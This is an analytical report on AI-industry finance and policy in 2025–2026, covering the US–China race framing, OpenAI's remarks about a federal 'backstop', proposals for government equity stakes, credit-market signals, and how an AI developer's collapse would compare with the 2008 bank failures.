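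Competition with the United States is one plausible reason for the changes. Another is that the final rules were signed by six more government bodies whose job is to promote industry, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry. China's economy was also recovering poorly from the pandemic, and companies and legal scholars had criticized the draft as unworkable. Any of these other factors could have produced a milder text without a race.

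The Chinese and American governments have acted more alike than their political systems might suggest. Both relaxed or refused rules that would have slowed companies down, and both kept the power to stop products they feared. Beijing worries most about what a model might tell Chinese citizens, while the White House acted in June over what a model might help hackers do. Chinese companies at least had written rules to follow, although officials interpret them as they please.

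### When the China argument prevailed

The argument about the race with China worked best when one person made the decision. Sacks had to persuade only Trump, who already disliked regulation, and only for a morning. In the Senate, supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws had to convince senators who answered to governors, attorneys general and voters with their own reasons for wanting those laws. Federalism explains the moratorium's defeat much better than any change in opinion about China, and it also limited what Trump could do by executive order.

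Rules that did not yet exist were also easier to stop, because nobody could identify a particular person whom a cancelled testing scheme would have protected, whereas Blackburn could point to Tennessee's musicians.

Lobbying money alone does not explain regulatory outcomes well. Microsoft and Meta lost badly in the Senate. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg prevailed over Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also well funded, and in September almost all the leading developers together failed to persuade the president. Personal access to Trump mattered more than a company's budget, but it worked only for people who told him not to regulate.

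Incidents and new capabilities explain most of the moves to restrict AI. Without Mythos there would probably have been no June order, and without fears about its successors there would have been no export controls. But the attacks by AI agents that alarmed Amodei in September did not change Trump's mind. One difference is that in June the White House could stop one company's model for a few weeks while keeping control of the decision and avoiding a general rule, whereas Amodei was asking for a law that would bind the whole industry and the White House itself.

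This makes the value of forbearance uncertain for investors. The government is most likely to call the companies with the most capable models vital, but it has also blocked those companies' products. Khan warned in June that the restrictions would soon start "seriously impacting companies' bottom lines". Lenders who count on Washington to keep such a company in business must also consider that it might stop the company from selling its products.

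## Whether companies and investors expect a rescue

Lenders rarely say in public whether they expect the government to rescue a borrower, and borrowers have good reason to avoid the subject. But in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly discussed a federal guarantee.

### The backstop episode

On November 5, Friar told a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer that she hoped banks, private equity and perhaps government would help OpenAI pay for chips, according to a transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). Asked what government could offer, she said "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said this would make borrowing cheaper and increase the "loan to value", the share of a purchase that lenders will finance. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment,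 she replied "Exactly".

The loan-to-value ratio, the share of the purchase price that lenders will finance, matters as much as the interest rate. Suppose a company has $4 billion of its own to spend on chips. If lenders will finance 60%, it can borrow $6 billion and buy $10 billion worth. If a guarantee persuades them to finance 80%, it can borrow $16 billion and buy $20 billion worth. The guarantee would more than double the company's debt even if the interest rate stayed the same.

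Friar then turned immediately to China. She praised the government for understanding that AI is "almost a national strategic asset", and said the country had to ask whether it was doing enough to grow its AI industry in competition with China. An executive of the company that stood to gain was making the connection that worries critics of the race framing. But she also said that OpenAI had nothing to announce and that the White House only consulted it as an expert.

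Late that evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she said the word had "muddied the point" that government and industry both had to help build industrial capacity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* describes her original remarks as quite explicit in context. She had also used the word "guarantee" and explained what it would do for a borrower, so she had probably thought about the idea beforehand.

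David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". In the Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, he said the United States had at least five major frontier model companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. On November 7, anonymous officials said a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

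Sam Altman also responded on November 6, writing in a post, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). Republic World (2025) reports that his answer to whether OpenAI was trying to become too big to fail was an "unequivocal no". He added that if the company made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", and the economy "would be fine" (quoted in Egypt Independent).

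Altman did leave room for other kinds of support, saying the government could build its own data centres and guarantee loans for new American chip factories. He said OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for the factories. That doesn't fit Friar's answer very well, because she mentioned loan to value, which a company negotiates when it buys chips with borrowed money. A guarantee for a chip factory would go to a manufacturer such as Intel.

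### What OpenAI had already asked for

Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House to propose extending the federal tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. The credit was worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The owner of a $10 billion data centre that qualified in full would receive a credit of $3.5 billion.

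The letter also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers and cables. It presented this aid as a way to "counter the PRC" where China was distorting markets in copper, rare earths and other materials. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. Lehane wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year to close this "electron gap".

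Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but left out a large subsidy that OpenAI wanted for them. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The tax credit would have lowered the cost of building without committing the government to repay lenders. Lehane said it would "de-risk early investment, and unlock private capital".

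Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that the requests were part of a larger plan. In a letter to Sacks and his colleague Michael Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI might be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, leaving Washington no choice but to step in. She asked whether the administration had plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop". Warren raised the issue again in January 2026, noting that OpenAI had been asking for tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure since March 2025 (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

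Part of Warren's letter overstates what OpenAI requested. She said the company had asked for guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centres, but Lehane had suggested using that law to help manufacturers of materials and equipment. The requests also don't show that OpenAI expects a rescue, because a company that never expected to fail would still want a 35% tax credit.

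The episode is better evidence that OpenAI saw the value of a guarantee than that its lenders already assumed one. If lenders had been confident of a rescue, they would already have been offering the cheap, plentiful loans that Friar hoped a guarantee would bring. Reed Albergotti (2025) rejected the comparison with banks altogether in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, writing that there is no "too big to fail" in technology, where failure is normal. That is a fair description of start-ups, but OpenAI had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, which is unusual for a start-up.

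### Whether Sacks contradicted himself

Later that month Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and said "We can't afford to go backwards." Many readers took this as a hint that the government would step in after all. According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote the next day that he was puzzled anyone could read it as support for a bailout. He said he had already opposed one and did not think it necessary.

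The two statements are compatible if AI companies can fail one at a time. Sacks's promise of no bailout was about a single company, while his warning of a recession was about investment by the whole industry. If a bankrupt lab's customers and engineers moved to its competitors, total investment would hardly change. The statements conflict if OpenAI's failure would also scare investors away from its competitors, as Anton Leicht expects. Sacks would then have to accept the recession or help the company, and he has not said which he would choose.

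An investor could reasonably conclude from the two statements that Washington would let one lab fail but work hard to keep the boom going, perhaps with faster permits, lighter rules or more government purchases. These measures would make a default less likely, though they wouldn't repay lenders after one.

Sacks's warning also depends on his statement that AI investment accounted for about half of economic growth, which is easy to misread as half of the economy. In an economy growing by 2%, with AI investment supplying half of that, growth would fall to 1% if AI investment stayed level. Output would shrink only if AI investment fell a good deal or its decline reduced other spending.

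Other spending would probably fall somewhat. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that growth is more than a percentage point higher because of investment by AI firms and extra consumption by people whose shares have risen. Josh Bivens, an economist at the institute, calculates that people cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar of stock market wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion loss would reduce consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thinks this alone would probably not push a healthy economy into recession. A simultaneous collapse in data-centre construction would make a recession more likely, so Sacks's warning is plausible for a severe crash but not for an ordinary correction.

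In May 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks went further, writing that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Fortune (2026) reports that he attributed 75% of first-quarter growth to AI. His no-bailout promise would not bind his successor or the Treasury if a large AI company ran out of money.

### Proposals for public shareholdings

By the summer of 2026, politicians were arguing less about whether the government should guarantee AI companies' debts than about whether it should own their shares. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman pitched government ownership to Trump in early 2025. The public debate began in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. A few days later, Trump spoke favorably of a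 voluntary version.

| Proposal | Size of stake | How the public would get it | What would happen to the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50%, with votes and board seats | A one-time tax paid in shares | Cash payments and public goods |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated | Voluntary agreements | Possibly dividends to households |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | A gift of shares, which other labs would match | Payments through a public fund or savings accounts |

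Trump said the American public would become "a partner with the companies" and would like AI better as a result. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes growing hostility to AI among Trump's supporters, which gave him a political reason to say this. Vice President JD Vance later said the president favored shares over cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper. The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) valued the stake using OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

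The offer became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It may have been generous, but it also served OpenAI's interests. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* suggests that OpenAI was hedging against Sanders's much larger demand. Fortune (2026) noted in June that giving away a small stake before a share offering would cost OpenAI relatively little and win it political goodwill.

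No other lab had indicated by early July that it would match OpenAI's offer. Trump said in June that he had spoken to all the companies, but according to the *Fortune* article his announcement surprised Anthropic. In July both Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake, and *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gave the same account. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing in June that the key challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", so the denial doesn't mean that Anthropic objected to sharing the gains.

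The officials had not agreed on what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Mueller (2026), in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. Semafor wrote that a stake would probably never materialize, but suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could become a way to press for one. The debate was still going on November 1, when Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected that government shareholdings would concentrate even more power in Washington.

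### A share of the gains or a reason to protect the company

The case for a public stake is that AI may make its owners extremely rich while other people lose their jobs. If the public also helps the companies with land, contracts and perhaps a rescue, it seems fair for the public to share in their success. Shares do this better than a fixed fee because their value rises if the companies do far better than expected. Sanders also wanted votes and board seats so that the government could block decisions that might harm the public.

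However, households might wait a long time for any money. A company that spends everything on data centres pays no dividends, and selling the shares early would give up the later gains. Semafor quotes a sceptic named Rinehart asking what a share would mean if there were no normal dividends "for a very long time".

The objection to the government owning a stake in an AI company, which already applies to Intel, is that an owner wants the share price to rise. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would then have a financial incentive to help the company grow. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) applies this objection to safety, since officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial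 interest in the decision. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake at the March valuation would lose about $4.3 billion.

That loss would be tiny compared with the federal budget, and a government worried about a dangerous model could easily ignore it. The political pressure might be harder to ignore, especially under Bessent's plan, because parents who could see AI shares in their children's accounts would notice when a regulator's decision made the shares fall. A fund holding shares in many companies, as OpenAI proposed, would have little reason to save any one of them, since competitors might gain what that company lost. But the fund would lose from any rule that slowed the whole industry, including the kind of slowdown Amodei requested in September.

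Sacks used the rivalry with China to argue against public ownership. He wrote that America would not win the AI race if it beat China but ended up with "a CCP-style social credit system". He feared that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress and give officials control over what people could learn. The race with China can therefore be used to argue for keeping the state out of AI companies as well as for having the state help them.

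A government stake would still not guarantee OpenAI's debts. In a bankruptcy, lenders collect before shareholders do, so a government that owned 5% of OpenAI could lose its whole investment without owing the lenders anything. Spending $100 billion to save a stake worth $42.6 billion would also make little financial sense. Investors would have more reason to expect a rescue if the government put in money to get its shares, one of the options listed by The Financial Express. They might expect a government that had paid once to pay again, particularly if it had justified the first payment on security grounds.

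### What borrowing costs show

Prices are better evidence of lenders' beliefs than statements are, because a lender who misjudges the chance of a rescue loses money. An implicit guarantee should lower an AI company's borrowing costs and the price of insurance against its default, compared with equally risky companies in other industries.

Oracle is one of OpenAI's largest suppliers of computing power. In July, S&P Global Ratings cut its credit rating to one step above "junk", the grade for risky debt, according to Ifeng's *纳指跌至7月低点，白宫称AI不缺钱* (2026), a Chinese round-up of American financial reporting. S&P blamed the rapid growth of Oracle's AI infrastructure business. The round-up also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that at least one bank sold part of a loan for an Oracle data-centre project in New Mexico for less than 90% of its face value. Other banks had struggled earlier in the year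 to sell loans for Oracle projects in Texas and Wisconsin.

The price of five-year insurance against an Oracle default reached a record 261 basis points on October 8, which means that protecting $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $261,000 a year.

As with CoreWeave's default insurance, a price this high rules out a general belief that a rescue is certain, but not a belief that one is possible. Suppose a default would cost lenders 60% of their money and the insurance price reflected only expected losses. A price of 261 basis points would then imply a 4.35% chance of default each year if nobody expected a rescue, or 8.7% if everyone thought there was a 50% chance that the government would cover the losses. The price alone is not enough to tell which is right. Real insurance prices also include a reward for bearing risk, which makes the calculation harder.

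Friar's remarks and Sacks's denial came only a day apart, and prices around those dates could show how investors respond to news about a rescue. If insurance against default by Oracle or CoreWeave had become more expensive after the denial, while insurance on similarly indebted companies outside AI had not, lenders might have been counting on help. But prices could also have risen because Friar's remarks made investors wonder why OpenAI needed a guarantee. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need several such announcements, preferably on days without other news about the companies.

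Credit ratings are a more direct test. For many banks and state-linked companies, rating agencies publish one rating for the borrower on its own and another that includes expected government support. The difference between the two is the agency's estimate of what that support is worth. If an agency raised an AI company's rating for the same reason, that would be much stronger evidence of a guarantee than J.P. Morgan's suggestion that government might help pay for construction. S&P's stated reason for downgrading Oracle is evidence against a guarantee, because S&P treated the AI business as a source of risk and not as a reason to expect federal help.

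Investors may simply expect AI companies to make money. Anthropic's 2026 share-offering documents reported $6.6 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of the year, despite an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, according to Ifeng. That cash flow could attract investors without any help from Washington. The risk warnings in such documents would not settle whether companies or investors expect a rescue, because they are meant to tell buyers what might go wrong, and a company can hardly promise a rescue that no law provides.

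### What officials said when AI shares fell

When AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, officials had several chances to hint at a rescue. On October 21, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Systemic risks are those that could bring down the wider financial system. In dismissing them, Bessent also rejected the usual economic justification for a bailout.

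On November 2 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, conceded that some AI companies had worrying amounts of debt, but said plenty of rich companies might be ready to step in if one got into trouble. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney adds that he didn't think they would need to. In a private rescue of this kind, a stronger company buys a weaker one or takes over its debts. The government could still be involved, because it would have to decide whether to allow a merger.

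The worst day was November 5, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, and the seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value. Trump blamed the voters, writing that the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday" (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). The next day the Nasdaq rose 1.09%, and Trump defended the data-centre boom.

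On November 29 Hassett told CBS that the situation was nothing like the dot-com bubble, because AI companies were making a lot of money. Ifeng noted in its report on the interview that CoreWeave had lost $709 million in the third quarter. None of these statements offered public money to an AI company or its lenders.

That is some evidence against a guarantee, but the sell-off was a mild test. Falling share prices hurt shareholders, and governments often let shareholders bear their losses even in a bailout. An implicit guarantee mainly protects lenders, so officials would have to decide whether to mount a rescue only if a large AI company were about to miss its debt payments. Reassuring investors was also the easiest response for officials, whatever they planned for a worse crisis.

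The election result makes the fall in share prices hard to interpret. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that investors feared Democrats would slow the construction of data centres, and that voters had just supported restrictions in all but one of 41 local and state ballot measures. Those fears suggest that share prices had depended partly on political support for building. But a Congress with Warren's party in the majority might also be less willing to rescue OpenAI, and a fall in the expected chance of a rescue would also have lowered prices.

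## How far the collapse of an AI company would resemble 2008

In 2008 officials rescued banks because they feared that people and businesses would lose access to their money and that one bankruptcy would cause many more. An AI developer does not hold deposits, but its suppliers have borrowed heavily to serve it, and parts of the government use its models. Its failure could therefore cause financial damage, strategic damage, or both.

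### Why banks needed rescuing

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Depositors can take their money out at any time, and the investment banks of 2008 borrowed much of their money from other financial firms for days or weeks. A bank can't call in a 30-year mortgage that quickly. If too many lenders want their money back at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly, at whatever price it can get, which can ruin a bank that would have survived if everyone had waited. Each lender knows this and has a reason to withdraw first, so fear alone can start a run.

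Banks also have little money of their own to absorb losses. Suppose a bank owns assets worth $100 billion and borrowed $96 billion to buy them. If the assets lose 4% of their value, the shareholders' money is gone, and any further loss falls on the lenders. If a company had borrowed only half the cost of its assets, their value could fall by 50% before its lenders lost anything.

In 2007 Americans with poor credit or low incomes owed $1.3 trillion in "subprime" mortgages. Financial firms had bundled many of these loans into investments called collateralized debt obligations. According to the Open Markets Institute, these investments seemed so safe that much of the financial system came to depend on them. When borrowers began to default, nobody could easily tell which firms held the worst bundles, so lenders grew wary of all these firms.

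When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped rescue Bear Stearns in March 2008, it took on the risk of about $30 billion of the firm's assets. It needed more than a decade to sell them and earned roughly 1% a year, less than inflation. Anger over that rescue, and over the takeovers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, helped persuade officials to let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September. Panic then spread to AIG, which had insured other firms against losses on mortgage investments. The Fed's rescue of AIG came to more than $270 billion in today's money, and Congress soon approved cash injections, guarantees and purchases of bad assets for the whole financial industry. Even with this help, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and household wealth fell by $17 trillion, according to Ramzanali.

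The 2008 crisis made the largest banks even larger. JPMorgan absorbed Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo merged with Wachovia. Officials encouraged these mergers and helped negotiate some of them. The mergers were a quick way to contain the panic, but the four biggest banks now hold more than $9 trillion of assets. That would make the failure of any one of them even harder to accept.

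### Banks and AI companies compared

A developer such as OpenAI can't suffer an ordinary bank run, because shareholders can't ask the company for their money back. But a company that spends more than it earns needs investors to keep putting in money, and each investor will want to know whether the others are still willing. If they all lose confidence, the company runs out of cash. That would probably take months, giving managers and officials time to arrange a sale, whereas regulators had one weekend to decide what to do about Silicon Valley Bank.

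| | Large bank | AI developer | Hyperscaler | Data-centre lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding that can disappear | Deposits and short-term loans, within hours | New investment, over months | Little, because it has profits and long-term bonds | Investors' withdrawals, which many funds can limit |
| Leverage | Very high | Some debt and enormous spending commitments | Moderate debt, plus leases and guarantees | Often high on individual projects |
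| Main links | Other banks and funds | Cloud and chip companies, some of which own its shares | Developers, builders, chipmakers and bondholders | Banks, insurers and pension funds |
| Everyday role | Payments, wages and credit | Software, research and office work | Websites, business systems and public services | None directly |
| Replacement | Very hard in a panic | Feasible while rivals are close behind | Hard to do quickly | Easy, unless all lenders take fright together |

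Of the three AI businesses, the lenders look most like banks, because they invest other people's money in loans that are hard to sell. Early in 2026, worried investors tried to withdraw money from Blue Owl, which helped finance Meta's Louisiana data centre, and the firm restricted withdrawals. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, says that similar funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans all at once, but investors may not be able to get their money when they need it.

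### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the quarter before. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The Associated Press reported that the company went public on November 19 in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record. A company that can sell shares on that scale is unlikely to run out of cash soon.

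Anthropic's spending commitments are the greater danger. The company disclosed in its filing about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It could afford them if it keeps growing at anything like its past rate, but quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and few companies sustain even 47% quarterly growth for long.

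OpenAI looks more exposed. The Open Markets Institute reports that OpenAI planned to spend an average of $120 billion a year on capital projects until 2030, about nine times its 2025 revenue. About 70% of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, though only 5% of users subscribed. These figures date from early 2026, and the company's sales have grown since. But in December, Fortune relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

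By then investors had turned against many AI companies. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. On December 4 the Nasdaq closed slightly below its level at the end of the November 5 rout, Xinhua reported. Yet Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price that day. Investors were still distinguishing between AI companies, which gives some reason to doubt that trouble at one would cut off money for all of them. But no leading developer has failed yet, and a bankruptcy would test much more severely whether investors keep making that distinction.

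### How losses could spread

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that mostly hurts the AI industry from a crash that damages the whole economy. The dot-com crash of 2000 is the model for an industry bust. Of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched in the boom, 4,800 were gone by mid-2003. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, and the Nasdaq fell by 80% and took 15 years to recover. The United States had a recession in 2001, but its banking system kept working. In an economy-wide crash, banks, insurers and investment funds would also take heavy losses and lend less to businesses unrelated to AI.

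Circular financing is one way for trouble to spread. If OpenAI cut its spending, its cloud suppliers would lose sales and buy fewer chips. Some of these suppliers also own OpenAI shares, so they would lose part of their investment too. Guarantees can also spread losses. Hut 8 and Fluidstack are building an $8 billion data centre for Anthropic, with financing from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. Google guarantees the financing, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it could lose money in all three ways if Anthropic failed.

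Google could afford that, so its guarantee would protect the banks. AIG's insurance failed in 2008 because AIG had promised far more than it could pay. Chipmakers' guarantees are more worrying. According to 樊, these guarantees are often promises that chips serving as security for a loan will keep a certain value. In a crash, a chipmaker might have to honour many such promises just as its own sales collapsed.

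Debt could spread the damage further. In late 2025 the major AI companies' capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. By October 2026, investors held an estimated $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt tied to AI computing. That is close to the $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2007, but only about half as much after adjusting for inflation. Technology companies with good credit ratings issued most of the AI debt, whereas subprime borrowers had few financial reserves.

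Counting only debt understates what the companies owe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Their recorded debt was just over $800 billion in mid-2026. A commitment to rent a data centre is less dangerous than a loan of the same size, because the company gets something useful for its money and may be able to sublet it. But if the company goes bankrupt and stops paying rent, the data centre's owner may be unable to repay its own lenders.

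Lenders' losses would depend on what the building and its chips would sell for without the tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus using one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Suppose lenders supply 80% of the cost, or about $33 billion, and the tenant then goes bankrupt. If the buildings and power supply keep their full value but the equipment sells for only 40% of what it cost, the lenders get back about $25 billion and lose a quarter of their money. The loss on one campus would be manageable, but many campuses depend on the same few tenants, so lenders with loans to several projects may be less diversified than they appear.

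Banks carry a large but not obviously dangerous share of this risk. The largest bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion in AI exposure, according to a Fed report covered in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure includes lending to big technology firms and electricity companies, many of which would survive a bust. A loss of a tenth of the total would be about $100 billion, and the Fed says the banks' capital is near record levels. It judges the banking system sound and the risk of a run on its funding moderate. However, hedge funds and life insurers have borrowed heavily, and private loans make it difficult to measure how much AI debt exists. In 2008, uncertainty about who would bear the losses caused much of the damage.

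Falling share prices would hurt far more people than unpaid loans would. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could wipe out over $20 trillion of American household wealth. By Josh Bivens's rule that people spend two cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, spending would fall by about $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, which could help cause a recession. But people who bought shares with their own savings can lose money without defaulting on a loan, so a fall in share prices is less likely than a wave of bad loans to make banks fail.

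### Whether bankruptcy would be enough

Matthew Scherer argues in his report for the Open Markets Institute that isolating a failing company protects other companies just as well as rescuing it, and that bankruptcy does this for most companies. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a court stops creditors from seizing a company's assets while the company keeps operating and renegotiates its debts. Unlike a technology company, a big bank holds money that customers need for wages and bills, so it can't spend months in a process that would trap that money.

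This is persuasive for a specialist developer. Its investors would lose money and some customers would have to change suppliers, but people could still buy food and pay rent. It is less reassuring about the funds that lent to data centres. Scherer accepts that these funds could be in danger, but would rather change how financial firms fail than rescue the companies that borrowed from them. A developer in Chapter 11 would also need money to keep paying for computing power, or its service would stop, and private lenders might refuse to lend in the middle of a crash.

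Some of Scherer's other points now look weaker. He argued in early 2026 that generative AI was too unreliable to matter much to national security and that the industry had no clear path to profit. Since then, AI models have found weaknesses in internet cryptography, and Anthropic has reported a quarterly operating profit. His argument about bankruptcy still holds, because Chapter 11 is meant for companies that are worth more if they keep operating than if they are broken up.

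Scherer's reply works less well for the hyperscalers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airports, courts and hospitals. Daily life depends on cloud services in a similar way, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about two-thirds of them worldwide, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026). If one of these companies suddenly stopped operating, many businesses would stop too. But all three have large profits from older businesses, and Chapter 11 would let even an insolvent cloud company keep its machines running.

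Smaller cloud companies would probably fail first, and the largest companies could buy them cheaply. As with the banks in 2008, officials in a hurry might allow mergers they would normally block. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares this danger to what happened with the railroads and warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A bust might therefore create a company that is too big to fail, even if none exists when the bust begins.

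### How much economic growth depends on AI

Claims that AI drives most American growth make any failure in the industry sound like a national emergency. One widely repeated figure, from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, is that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Furman said at the time that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

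*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier path. It estimates that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. That spending amounted to 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of it went on imported equipment, whose production counts towards other countries' GDP. The boom in AI shares also encouraged people to spend more, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

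The 92% figure compares the rise in one kind of spending with the growth of the whole economy. It doesn't subtract imported equipment or account for what people would otherwise have done with the money. David Sacks's figures for AI's share of growth can be misread in the same way. Furman's later estimate is more useful to a government considering a rescue, because it comes closer to measuring what the country would lose.

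If construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but cautions that it is only one model. The Economic Policy Institute put AI's contribution to growth higher, but left open how much of the investment is imports.

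A more serious limitation is that a bust in the Fed's model is roughly a boom in reverse. In 2008 the bust was much sharper than the boom, because frightened lenders cut off healthy borrowers as well as bad ones. Furman's simulation is therefore a better guide to a bust that stays within the AI industry than to an economy-wide crash.

It also leaves out any productivity gains that AI has already brought, which a failure might take away. These gains seem small so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds little effect on national productivity and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026, and it notes that adoption is growing fast, so the economy may depend on AI more each year.

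### What would be left of a bankrupt developer

Even if a developer's failure would do little harm to the economy, the government might want to rescue the company to preserve its models. But the models would survive bankruptcy. A buyer could copy the weights onto its own machines, and a court could let the company keep serving customers until a buyer came forward. The buyer would need enough suitable chips. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a mixture of Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, so a buyer that used only one kind might have to rewrite some software. The risk of theft would also rise, since a struggling company might cut its security staff and departing employees might take secrets with them.

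A bankruptcy court can sell an AI company's models, but it can't sell the engineers who built them. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that only a small number of engineers can build frontier models, and that labs have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Most would soon find work at another lab. The bankrupt company would lose its ability to make better models, but the United States would keep most of the talent unless engineers moved abroad. The country would still lose some of what the team knew how to do together, along with research that no other lab was pursuing.

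The chips would keep working, and cloud companies that had rented them to the failed developer could rent them to others. But chips lose value quickly because they last less than a decade and Nvidia releases new ones every year, so a court case that left them idle for a year would waste much of their value.

Government users would find it harder to switch to another company's AI than people who chat with a model at home would. Gertz and Kilcrease expect established companies to have difficulty replacing AI applications built into their daily work, and the same is probably true of agencies. Switching would be easier if the application could run on a different company's model, so the Pentagon's agreements with four developers should help.

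The US government has already shown that it can tolerate some interruption. It told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and later blocked the release of the company's best new models. Officials would hardly have done this if they had thought a brief loss of access would be a disaster. However, the government could reverse those decisions, unlike a bankruptcy.

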